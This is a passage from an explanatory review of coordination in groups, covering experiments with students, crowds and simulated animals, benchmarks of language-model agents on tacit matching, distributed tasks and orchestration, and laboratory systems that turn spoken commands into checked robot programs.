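| Network | Colours needed | Average distance between members, in links | Games solved | Average duration in seconds (unsolved games count as 300) | Colour changes needed by a simple program |
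|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.76 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.63 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.34 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2 | 2.31 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, two links per newcomer | 3 | 2.63 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Hubs, three links per newcomer | 4 | 2.08 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

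Extra links on the ring gave each student more neighbours to avoid, but made the group faster. Kearns and colleagues suggest that conflicts had a shorter distance to travel before the group resolved them. The ring-based networks also have only two correct colourings, one the reverse of the other, so the task amounted to agreeing on which one to use. Later work at the same university found that more long-distance links made agreement easier but colouring harder, so the benefit of extra links may not extend to networks that need more colours. The hub networks needed more colours, so their poor results cannot be attributed to their shape alone.

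The last column shows the results for a program that repeatedly chose a random member in conflict and gave it a colour that none of its neighbours had, or a random colour if none was free. Among the ring-based networks, the program's order of difficulty was exactly the reverse of the students'. This is probably because a member with many neighbours seldom has a free colour, so the program often has to choose at random. A network that suits people may therefore be a bad choice for simple software.

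Showing the students the whole network instead of only their neighbours did not always help either. It made them faster on the ring-based networks, where they could see which of the two colourings the group was closer to. On the hub networks, they failed all four games with the full view but solved six of the eight with a local view. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the students were overloaded or that distant activity distracted them from their own part. A computer might not have either problem.

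The experiment also compared a common objective with a local one. In one session, all the students earned $5 if the whole network was correctly coloured. In the other, each student earned $5 if their own colour differed from their neighbours' at the end, a condition they could check on their own screen. The results showed no noteworthy difference, although a comparison based on 38 games across six networks could easily miss a moderate difference.

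Students also got out of dead ends by deliberately creating conflicts. On 181 occasions, a student who had no conflict with any neighbour created one, and many later said they had wanted to get the group moving again. An agent that changes its choice only when it gains from the change would never do this. A designer could have agents make occasional random changes, but an agent with little contact might then upset a good arrangement without finding out.

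### When a minority has the most links

Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, gave 36 students the opposite task of agreeing on one of two colours within a minute. They earned nothing unless all 36 agreed, but some earned more for one colour and some for the other, for instance $1.25 rather than $0.75. So the students were not a team in the strict sense, although they all preferred agreeing on either colour to not agreeing.

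The experimenters also scrambled the colours, so that what one student saw as red might appear blue to another. Otherwise the students could have settled on red after the first success and played it in every later game.

The students agreed in 55 of 81 games. In 27 of the games, the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most links preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The groups agreed in 24 of these, always on the minority's colour. Most students started with the majority's colour, then switched as they saw what their well-connected neighbours were doing.

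In the other 54 games, two camps of 18 had opposite preferences. The students solved 14 of 18 games when most links ran between the camps, compared with 17 of 36 when at least as many links ran within the camps as between them. Across all 81 games, groups agreed more often when one side cared more than the other. They agreed in 22 of 27 games when one side had a strong preference and the other a weak one, but in only 14 of 27 when both had strong preferences.

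This success depended on people's willingness to give in. Even the highest-earning student accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 successful games. Machines that never gave in would block agreement whenever two of them had different preferred colours. If only one machine never gave in, the others would have to adopt its colour or fail to reach agreement.

The result does not seem to depend entirely on human judgement, though. Kearns and colleagues simulated agents that choose colour $c$ with probability proportional to $w(c)f(c)$, where $w(c)$ is the agent's payment for agreement on $c$ and $f(c)$ is the share of its neighbours who currently have that colour. For example, an agent that earns $1.50 for red and $0.50 for blue is equally likely to choose either when three quarters of its neighbours are blue. The times these agents took to agree correlated with the students' times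 at 0.60.

### A few who know the way

Sometimes only a few members know the goal, and the others can only watch where they go. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, modelled this with simulated animals that cannot signal or tell who is informed. Each animal turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If none is, it moves towards the neighbours within its range and lines up with them. This gives it a desired direction $\hat d_i$. An informed animal also has a preferred direction $g_i$, to which it gives the weight $\omega$:

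$$d_i' = \frac{\hat d_i + \omega g_i}{|\hat d_i + \omega g_i|}.$$

If an agent's neighbours draw it north, its goal is east and $\omega$ is 0.5, it heads about 27 degrees east of north. Its neighbours then partly align with it, and the turn spreads through the group.

In these simulations, larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with the same accuracy. In a group of 50 with 5 informed members, for example, a higher $\omega$ could make the group more accurate but also more likely to break up, because the informed members left the others behind.

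Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues (2008), in *Consensus decision making in human crowds*, tested the idea on groups of eight people in a circle 10 metres across, with 16 numbers around the edge. Everyone had to keep walking and stay with the group without talking or gesturing. Informed members also had secret instructions to go to a certain number. With one informed person, or 12.5 percent of the group, the 20 groups finished much closer to the target than with none. A second informed person did not significantly improve accuracy further, but only groups with two were significantly faster than groups with none.

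Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009) went on to test crowds of 100 and 200 in *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*. Wu and Sun (2014) report in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans* that when 5 people in a crowd of 200 knew the target, only 5 percent of the crowd reached it. With 10 informed people, 89 percent arrived after 250 seconds, and with 20, the whole crowd arrived in 75 seconds. These figures come from a single crowd, and Wu and Sun report that Dyer's group called them anecdotal, so they do not establish that informing 5 or 10 percent of a crowd is enough for crowds in general or for robots.

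The experimenters also could not remove every signal. In the groups of eight, informed people often glanced over their shoulders or walked backwards towards the target while facing the others. People understand such behaviour without training, but a designer would have to build it into a robot. In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups*, Boos, Pritz and colleagues (2014) ruled out glances by using a computer game in which people moved pieces and could see only the movements of nearby players. An informed minority still led the majority to its goal. *How collective reward structure impedes group decision making* reports that these minorities led by moving first and staying together, which robots could also do.

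Where the informed people start also matters. Dyer and colleagues found that groups of ten did best with one informed person in the centre and one at the edge. In Wu and Sun's simulation, two in the centre worked best, perhaps because the simulation left out the difficulty of moving when other people are in the way. Robots in a tight formation would have the same difficulty.

This kind of guidance moves the whole group towards the goal, but most members do not know what the goal is, so they cannot continue the mission if the informed members break down. Followers also do not need to know who is informed, so they cannot tell a loyal guide from an impostor who walks confidently in the wrong direction.

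### Guides who disagree

Couzin and colleagues also gave two sets of informed animals different goals. When the sets were equal in size, the group took the average of their preferred directions if these were similar, and chose one at random if they were far apart. When a group of 100 had one set of 6 and another of 5, the group usually chose the larger set's direction if the two directions were far enough apart, although no animal knew which set was larger.

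Couzin and colleagues found that when informed animals gave their goal more weight while the group was moving towards it and less weight otherwise, groups chose one direction instead of averaging them, even when the directions were closer together. They suggest their model could help designers of robot groups, which could use the same rule without exchanging messages.

In the experiments with eight people, the conflicting targets were on opposite sides of the circle, and groups usually followed the larger side. When three people knew one target and two knew the other, 15 of 20 groups went with the majority. With four against two, 10 of 12 did. With three against one, 9 of 12 did, while one group followed the minority and two finished near neither target. When the sides were equal, the pair that started closer together was more likely to win.

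Dyer and colleagues found no significant loss of speed or accuracy from disagreement, but their measure of accuracy favours divided groups. It counts the distance to the nearer of the two targets. A group that stopped at a random number would on average be two places from the nearer of two opposite targets, but four places from a single target. Three groups also split during these trials. The experimenters reminded them to stay together and repeated the trial, so the figures show which way a group goes if it stays together, but exclude the splits that a real mission would have to handle.

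## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its goal, observations and messages as text and replies in text. It can therefore take on a new goal as soon as someone writes one down, which the trained StarCraft and Hanabi agents could not do. Its training on human writing may also help it find focal points.

### Matching a partner without messages

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, using the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There are 14 questions for each city. Each lists a few options, and the player must pick one freely, guess what someone else picked, or try to choose the same one as a partner.

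The main comparison uses seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They date from 2024 and 2025, so by late 2026 they were between one and two and a half years old. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. If $m_j$ of $n$ answers name option $j$, and there are $m$ options, the score is

$$m\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The sum is the probability that two answers drawn at random match. Multiplying it by the number of options, $m$, gives random choosers a score of about 1 for any $m$. With five options, a perfect score is 5.

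| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' scores are high, but the instruction to match a partner raised them by only 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.73 and 0.98 for people. Most of the models' success therefore comes from similar models giving similar answers whether or not they are trying to match. Mehta and colleagues included participants who picked freely in their experiment to detect this kind of accidental agreement.

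The table compares models within one family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from different families, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham. They also report that people stayed ahead in Nottingham when all the models came from one family, but the Llama figure in the table contradicts this, so the result for Nottingham is uncertain.

When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which fails to produce a match if two agents see the list in different orders. When the instruction recommended the most distinctive option, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their matching score was 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But a person and a model would usually have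 failed to match, since the person would have chosen Florida and the model Ontario.

In another question, people agreed strongly on winning money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Models frequently chose 1979 from a list of years that included 2000, because it was the only prime number on the list.

Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option on a shuffled list. But a short instruction to choose like a person from Nottingham raised mixed groups of models to the human score or above.

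Aharon and colleagues also combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the standard instruction, the score for matching a partner was lower than for people alone, by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam. With the instruction about local culture, the drops were 0.49 and 0.09. The standard instruction described the partner as another language model rather than a person, which probably explains part of the larger drops. A designer can easily correct this by saying who the partner is.

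### Dividing tasks without messages

Agents that must divide up work need to make different choices, and they may prefer different divisions. Aharon and colleagues adapted a game with both features, the Bargaining Table, for language models. Two players have squares on a board with several disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, the player they named receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value.

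| Who plays | Combined total of both players |
|---|---|
| Two students | 51.5 |
| A language model as the blue player, with a student | 60.8 |
| A program that assigns each disk to the nearest player, with a student | 65.6 |
| Two programs that claim every disk for themselves | −41.6 |

As the other player, the model did better than a student, but a one-line rule based on nearness did better than the model. The combined total was 61.3 with the model and 75.7 with the rule. Nearness probably works well here because the students also used it, so the program could follow a convention it had never discussed with them. However, each student was trying to earn points individually, not directly aiming for a high combined total.

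Aharon and colleagues also had models predict where missing hikers would be found, using maps from 65 real searches. The most effective of their instructions to look for places that attract people reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more in the 36 cases where a model that could see the true location had judged it a natural place to search, reducing the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. A search team could not identify these cases beforehand, because the judgement depends on knowing the true location.

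### Talking only to neighbours

Agents that can exchange messages don't have to guess what their partners find natural. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can use messages to organize themselves. Each agent knows its own name, its neighbours' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds. In each round, all the agents write to their neighbours at the same time and see the replies only in the next round. Messages always arrive, and no agent lies.

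The agents have five tasks:

- In colouring, each agent chooses a group that none of its neighbours has chosen.
- In consensus, all the agents give the same answer, either 0 or 1.
- In leader election, exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- In matching, neighbours form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours.
- In vertex cover, the agents choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, and no coordinator is superfluous.

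Grötschla and colleagues used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, each made up of copies of a single model. They counted a task as solved only if every agent's answer was right. The models come from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. For six of the ten models, the table shows the percentage of networks that solved each task.

| Model | Colouring | Consensus | Leader election | Matching | Vertex cover |
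|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 99 | 89 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 100 | 96 | 55 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 92 | 92 | 33 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21 | 67 | 38 | 30 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 69 | 19 | 18 | 8 |

The agents in the consensus task start without values of their own, so they would solve it without any messages if they all answered 0. The task therefore does not test whether agents can settle a real disagreement.

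The colouring task resembles the one that Kearns and colleagues gave to students, who usually solved it. The models' problem was easier in one respect. There was always one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so an agent in conflict could always find a free colour. But the students could watch their neighbours and change colours for five minutes, whereas the models had only four to six rounds, so the two results do not establish that people are better at the task.

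Larger networks did much worse. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 it solved almost nothing. Part of this decline follows from the strict scoring, which requires every agent to be right. If each agent independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, a group of 16 succeeds 85 percent of the time and a group of 100 only 37 percent. A real mission may not need every agent to be right, but in leader election a single extra leader is enough to send the team conflicting orders.

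### Why agents fail to agree when a simple rule would work

A short algorithm solves leader election every time. In each round, every agent tells its neighbours the alphabetically first name it has heard so far, including its own. Let $D$ be the number of links between the two agents that are farthest apart. After $D$ rounds, the alphabetically first name has reached everyone, and the agent with that name declares itself the leader. Grötschla and colleagues gave the agents $2D+1$ rounds, more than twice the number needed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the task only 19 percent of the time.

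The transcripts suggest why. Some agents chose a strategy and followed it without telling their neighbours. Others agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out in the remaining rounds. The proof that a leader can be chosen in time assumes that all the agents run the same algorithm from the first round. The language models first had to agree on an algorithm, which is itself a coordination problem.

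This is a protocol failure, meaning that the rules do not settle who decides, when to stop, or which of several acceptable plans to follow. It differs from a communication failure, in which an agent lacks a fact because another agent omitted it or expressed it badly, or because the message was lost. It also differs from a reasoning failure, in which an agent has the facts it needs but draws the wrong conclusion. Better radios help only with lost messages, and a more capable model may still choose a different plan from its neighbours.

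Colouring has its own protocol problem. The agents act simultaneously, so two neighbours with the same colour may both switch to the same new colour, like the two searchers who kept moving back and forth between sites. Instructing the agent with the alphabetically earlier name to keep its colour would prevent this. With enough colours, the group would then always reach a correct colouring, although a large network might need more rounds than the agents had.

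Even without such rules, some agents noticed that two of their neighbours had chosen conflicting colours and helped them resolve the conflict. The best models also solved leader election in nearly every network. A designer can write an explicit rule in a few lines of text, and then doesn't need to rely on the agents to work out coordination themselves.

### Computing an answer from divided data

In AgentsNet, each agent's only private information is about its own links. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides some data equally among the agents and requires the group to produce a result that depends on all of it. For example, each of 100 agents might have a list of numbers, and every agent must submit the largest number across all the lists.

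Their 30 tasks fall into three groups. In the first, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the second, the agents depend mainly on their neighbours, for example when each needs the running total up to its own position. The hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, may require every agent to hear from every other.

Liu and colleagues tested 54 configurations, combining six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, three models and three ways of communicating: messages to individuals, broadcasts to everyone and shared files. Of the three models, all released in 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 percent. The table gives DeepSeek's success rates in percent.

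| Number of agents | Collecting partial results | Working mainly with neighbours | Exchanging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

The agents often found a suitable communication pattern by themselves. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. For the running total, they wrote mostly to their neighbours, and for sorting, nearly every agent wrote to every other agent. They still frequently submitted wrong answers.

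The best way of communicating depended on the model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, at 40.4 percent, and worst with shared files, at 31.5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B did best with individual messages, at 20.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs, half of which had succeeded. They found three common failures, and a run could have more than one. The last column of the table gives a remedy that follows from the nature of each failure.

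| Failure | Share of runs | Example | A rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting too early | 37.2% | An agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents | Count the reports and wait until all have arrived |
| Submitting different answers | 29.9% | 100 agents gave 12 different answers, although 86 of them agreed | Have one named agent announce the answer |
| Calculating incorrectly | 28.6% | An agent with all the data submitted 619 instead of 620 | Leave the arithmetic to ordinary software |

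Liu and colleagues call the overall problem a gap between communication and reasoning. They count it as a reasoning failure when an agent misjudges whether it has enough information. But the first two failures can also arise because the agents have no common rule for when to stop or whose answer to adopt. If the designer supplies those rules, the agents don't need to make these judgements. The calculation errors were the only failures in which an agent certainly had all the information it needed.

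The first remedy can fail in missions with poor communication. A collector that waits for 100 reports will wait forever if one agent has broken down, so it also needs a deadline and a rule for answering with incomplete data.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, to separate the difficulty of coordinating from that of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with as much data as ten agents would have between them succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for ten agents.

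This comparison supports the paper's claim that coordination causes much of the loss, but much of the decline in larger groups may come from the larger amount of data. On the easiest tasks, the single agent's success fell from 96.7 percent with two agents' worth of data to 20 percent with a hundred agents' worth. The exact size of the loss is also unclear because the paper's figures conflict. In this comparison, two GPT-OSS-120B agents average 62 percent across the three groups of tasks, but the paper's main results list 34 percent for two agents using that model and 61 percent for two using DeepSeek.

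Agents that chose a collector without being told to did worse on the hardest tasks, because the collector received more data than it could process. Rules about who collects what would have to account for this limit, for instance by having agents combine their results in small groups first.

### Describing one structure from three sides

A robot's view of a building site is harder to put into a message than a number, and the robot may not know which part of the view the other agents need. Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied this problem in *CRAFT*, using a structure of coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid. Three agents, called Directors, each see one wall of the finished structure. A fourth, the Builder, sees only the blocks placed so far and the Directors' messages, so no agent can work out the whole design alone.

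In each of 20 turns, one to three Directors speak, and the Builder then places or removes one block or asks for clarification. Nath and colleagues tested eight models with publicly available weights and seven leading commercial models on 20 structures. They counted how many blocks had the correct colour and position after the last turn, and also used two looser measures of similarity to the target.

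The value of a message in this game, like a searcher's marginal contribution, depends on what it adds to what the others have already said. If two Directors describe the same corner block, the second message adds nothing, however accurate it is. A Director must therefore track what the Builder already knows as well as its own view.

Each Director writes down private reasoning before it composes its public message, which lets the experimenters distinguish several failures. If the private reasoning names the wrong missing block, the Director has misunderstood its own view. If the reasoning is right but the message leaves out the block's position, the Director has failed to communicate it. The three messages can also each be clear but together not give the Builder what it needs. Nath and colleagues used other language models to grade the reasoning and the messages, so these diagnoses depend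 on the accuracy of those grades.

In the experiments, models with stronger reasoning did not reliably coordinate better, and better individual messages did not guarantee a better structure. Some groups fell into "correction spirals". The Directors' differing views make disagreements easy to start, because one Director may see the full length of a large block while another sees only its end and takes it for a small one. Each could then ask the Builder to undo what the other had requested.

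The Builder also received a list of moves that would bring the structure closer to the target. Nath and colleagues added the list so that a weak Builder would not hide the quality of the Directors' messages. But the list also lets the Builder make some progress with poor instructions, which a robot on a real site could not do. In one recorded case, people working on a similar puzzle needed 23 turns of conversation to settle a single action, so the models' 20 turns for a whole structure left little time to clear up misunderstandings.

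### With and without an orchestrator

An orchestrator is an obvious remedy for groups that cannot agree on a plan or on an answer. It divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work without contact, and a program joins their results together without comparing them.
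- In a centralized group, an orchestrator assigns work to the others and checks what they return.
- In a decentralized group, all the agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its other members can also exchange some messages directly.

The current version covers 260 combinations of arrangement, model and test, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By late 2026, the newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year old, and the oldest more than a year and a half. All the arrangements used the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. The table shows the average success rate in percent on five of the six tests.

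| Test | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Financial analysis gained most because it divides naturally. One agent can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and then their findings can be combined. In Minecraft, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent can look up a recipe, move the material and make the object in three steps. A centralized group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed any real work. The messages between agents used up part of the budget without producing anything.

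The centralized groups also did poorly on the sixth test, a set of command-line tasks, succeeding 27.8 percent of the time compared with 34.4 percent for a single agent. This test and the software test used only 20 tasks for each combination, so individual results may be off by about 20 percentage points. The averages over many models are more reliable.

Across all six tests, centralized groups succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, decentralized groups 47.7 percent and single agents 46.6 percent. On average, having an orchestrator made little difference, and whether the task could be divided mattered far more.

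Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent. The office tasks are a partial exception, since decentralized groups did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back, but it was much worse at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar type of test.

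If there is an orchestrator, it may not need to be the most capable agent. In the web test, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong one. This held for each of the three companies' models.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized groups by 7.8, hybrids by 5.1 and centralized agents by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work arises from failures of coordination. They do not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

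The difference in failed tasks is much smaller. Independent agents failed 63 percent of the time overall, compared with 53.4 percent for single agents, a ratio of about 1.18. Kim and colleagues give a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for such ratios. When they controlled for other features of coordination in their statistical model, the larger error figures had no significant direct effect on performance.

Independent agents failed to use a fact established earlier in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 11.2 percent for decentralized groups, which relied on open discussion, and 8.3 percent for centralized groups, which had an orchestrator. Agents misread messages or came into conflict over who should do what in 3.2 percent of cases in decentralized groups and 1.8 percent in centralized groups. The share was 12.4 percent in hybrid groups, which had to follow the rules of both.

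The poor result for independent agents also depends on how the experimenters combined the agents' work. The program that joined the results did not compare them or take a vote. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 78.4 percent of the time, even though the agents never communicate. Agents that must work in isolation may therefore do better than these results suggest if someone can compare their answers afterwards.

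### Delegating without a central orchestrator

An orchestrator is a single point of failure, and an isolated agent may be unable to reach it. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes distributing the orchestrator's work. Whenever one agent delegates a task to another, the two create a record, called a commitment, of the expected result, the deadline, the permissions and how the first agent will check that the work is complete.

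Suppose searcher 1 has agreed to survey a site but needs a soil analysis that only searchers 2 and 3 can do. It proposes the analysis to searcher 2, which has no duty until it accepts. After that, searcher 2 must do the work and report any important change, while searcher 1 must monitor the work. If searcher 2's instrument breaks, searcher 1 can close the commitment and ask searcher 3 instead. Throughout, searcher 1 remains responsible to whoever assigned it the survey.

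Searcher 2 can delegate part of the analysis in the same way, so each agent orchestrates the work it has handed out. No agent needs to see the whole plan. Fixed rules block actions that do not fit the state of a commitment, such as starting work on a proposal that nobody has accepted or reopening a finished task.

This resembles the contract net, in which a contractor can also split its task and become a manager. The main addition is that the delegating agent has an explicit duty to monitor the task and intervene. The duty to report changes is similar to the one in the theory of joint intentions.

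Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism on mathematics, programming and two sets of tasks that require software tools. In the tool tasks, they divided the tools among the agents at random, so the agents had to delegate. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and GPT-5.4, from earlier in 2026. They report that their mechanism, without additional training, scored up to 18.7 points higher than strong centralized and decentralized rival systems.

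Among those rivals, the decentralized system AgentNet scored 49.1 and 50.0 on the two sets of tool tasks with GPT-5.4, while AgentVerse, which has a hand-designed structure, scored 66.5 and 71.9. Removing the orchestrator without reassigning its duties can therefore make a team perform worse.

The results do not contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who also found little overall difference between centralized and decentralized groups. Their decentralized agents discussed a task until they agreed, but no agent had a lasting duty to monitor another's work. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that such duties can replace much of what an orchestrator does. However, 18.7 points is the largest gain. The two papers also used different models and tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

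Nguyen and colleagues also report a gain of 10.2 points in what they call responsibility. Half of this score measures whether agents reported failures and then changed their actions. The mechanism explicitly requires both, so a gain in this half was to be expected. The other half measures whether the changed actions worked and whether the agents completed their tasks, which is stronger evidence of a practical benefit.

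The failures counted in this score were explicit error reports from a tool or the surrounding system. An isolated agent more often gets no reply at all. If searcher 2 stops replying, searcher 1 faces the same uncertainty as a manager in the contract net whose contractor's report never arrives. The mechanism removes the need to reach one central agent, but the two parties to each commitment still have to reach each other.

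### When members give false information

Grötschla and colleagues noticed that agents usually accepted what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network. This habit helps a loyal group settle on a plan quickly, but a disloyal member could exploit it, because one confident false claim might spread through the whole network.

The classical methods for reaching agreement when some agents lie, which Anand and Pappas tested on language models, guard against this. But the proofs for these methods cover only agents that follow them exactly.

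A loyal language model that makes a mistake may therefore count as a faulty member. Seven generals who send unsigned messages can tolerate two traitors. If one of the five loyal generals is a language model that miscounts the votes, the group has three faulty members and would need ten generals for the guarantee to hold. If each of the five loyal generals has a 5 percent chance of making such a mistake, at least one will do so in about 23 percent of runs. The group may still agree in those runs, but agreement is no longer guaranteed.

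A designer can restore the guarantee by having ordinary software carry out the method. The language model supplies its initial value or vote, and the software exchanges the messages, discards the extremes or counts the votes, and returns the result. The software can also check digital signatures, which a model cannot do reliably by reading them. But it cannot correct a bad value from a model that has misunderstood the mission, so that model still counts as a faulty member.

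## Laboratory experiments with robots

The agents in the previous section only exchanged text. Robots also have to find objects and move them across a room, while their wheels slip and their messages arrive late. Laboratory experiments include these difficulties, though in a small arena and usually for only a few runs. In two of the experiments below, a camera system supplied the robots' positions, and isolated robots could not rely on having one. Two systems in this section have so far run only on computers, although their designers intended them for robots.

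### One command for a whole team

A commander might tell a team to find a purple flag, bring it to a switch and go to a goal, without saying what each robot should do. A large language model can divide up such a task, but it needs more computing power than most robots can carry, and isolated robots cannot connect to one running elsewhere. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the large model only before the mission.

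They represent a task as a finite automaton, which is a set of subtasks with rules for moving from one to another. In the flag task, the robots start with "find the flag". The event "flag found" moves them on to "go to the switch", and "flag lost" moves them back. The preparation has three steps:

1. A language model that can also process images writes out the subtasks and rules for many tasks. A program steps through them at random and records which events led to which subtasks.
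2. A small recurrent network, meaning one with a memory, learns from these records to keep track of the current subtask.
3. A second network learns by trial and error, in a simulator, how to carry out each subtask.

The recurrent network updates its memory $x$ at each step $k$ according to

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1},\, p_k,\, E),$$

where $p_k$ lists the latest events and $E$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the command. The second network chooses the robot's movement from $x_k$ and from what the robot and its neighbours observe. Each robot carries both networks, so it can move on to a new subtask before or after its teammates do. The trained StarCraft agents could pursue only one goal, whereas these robots can switch to another when they receive a new $E$, provided the task resembles those in the training data.

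With seven tasks, the recurrent network picked the right subtask in every test sequence and ignored events from other tasks. It was less reliable when three robots started in different rooms and each received its own instruction. A confusing phrase, such as a request to "make your way smoothly to the second release plate", could start a robot on the wrong subtask.

A harder simulated test had two scouts, which could find casualties, and two carriers, which had to lift each casualty together. With 800 steps, all three trained methods in the table rescued both casualties every time. The table shows their success rates, in percent, with only 250 steps.

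| Method | Size of the part that tracks the task (adjustable numbers) | Either casualty first | Casualty 1 first | Casualty 2 first | No search for 2 before 1 is rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastián and colleagues' network | 0.16 million | 65 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Small language model | 26.8 million | 60 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| LATMOS, a network that receives no language | 1.5 million | 55 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
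| Llama 3.3, giving instructions during the mission | 70 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so most of the differences among the trained methods could be chance. LATMOS did about as well as the others in three of the four columns without knowing what the commander had asked for. The test therefore suggests that a very small network can keep up with a much larger one, but it is weak evidence that the robots made good use of the wording. Llama 3.3 failed because it could not keep the two carriers synchronized. It is a model from 2024 and gave new instructions only every 20 steps, so we can infer little from its result about newer models or more frequent instructions.

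Sebastián and colleagues then ran eight trials with three real wheeled robots and disrupted six of the trials, for instance by having a person move robots out of place. In one trial, the robots found the flag after about 3 seconds and "lost" it at 6 seconds. They went back, found it again at 9 seconds and carried on to the switch and the goal. The robots recovered from combinations of these disruptions, although they followed their paths poorly under the most extreme physical disturbances. Eight trials are too few to establish high reliability, since a system that fails one time in five would still succeed in all eight about 17 percent of the time.

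The robots in these trials needed no onboard language model, but they were not isolated. A separate computer processed the command and sent it to each robot, and a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

### Turning a command into a checked program

In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model writes a behaviour tree, a program that people and software can inspect before any robot runs it. By contrast, it is hard to tell from a neural network's internal numbers what a robot will do next. The tree contains conditions, such as "target detected", actions, such as "change colour to red", and other parts that determine their order or what to try if one of them fails.

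CommandSwarm first translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a classifier rejects commands that seem unsafe. The language model then writes the tree. An ordinary program called a parser checks that the tree has the correct form and that every condition and action is on an approved list. If the tree fails either check, nothing runs.

Majeed and Majid tested this on 50 commands with Falcon3, a model small enough to run on modest hardware. When the instructions contained no example of a finished tree, the parser rejected everything the model wrote. Further training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees raised the acceptance rate to 72 percent. With two examples in the instructions, the parser accepted 94 percent before the extra training and 98 percent after.

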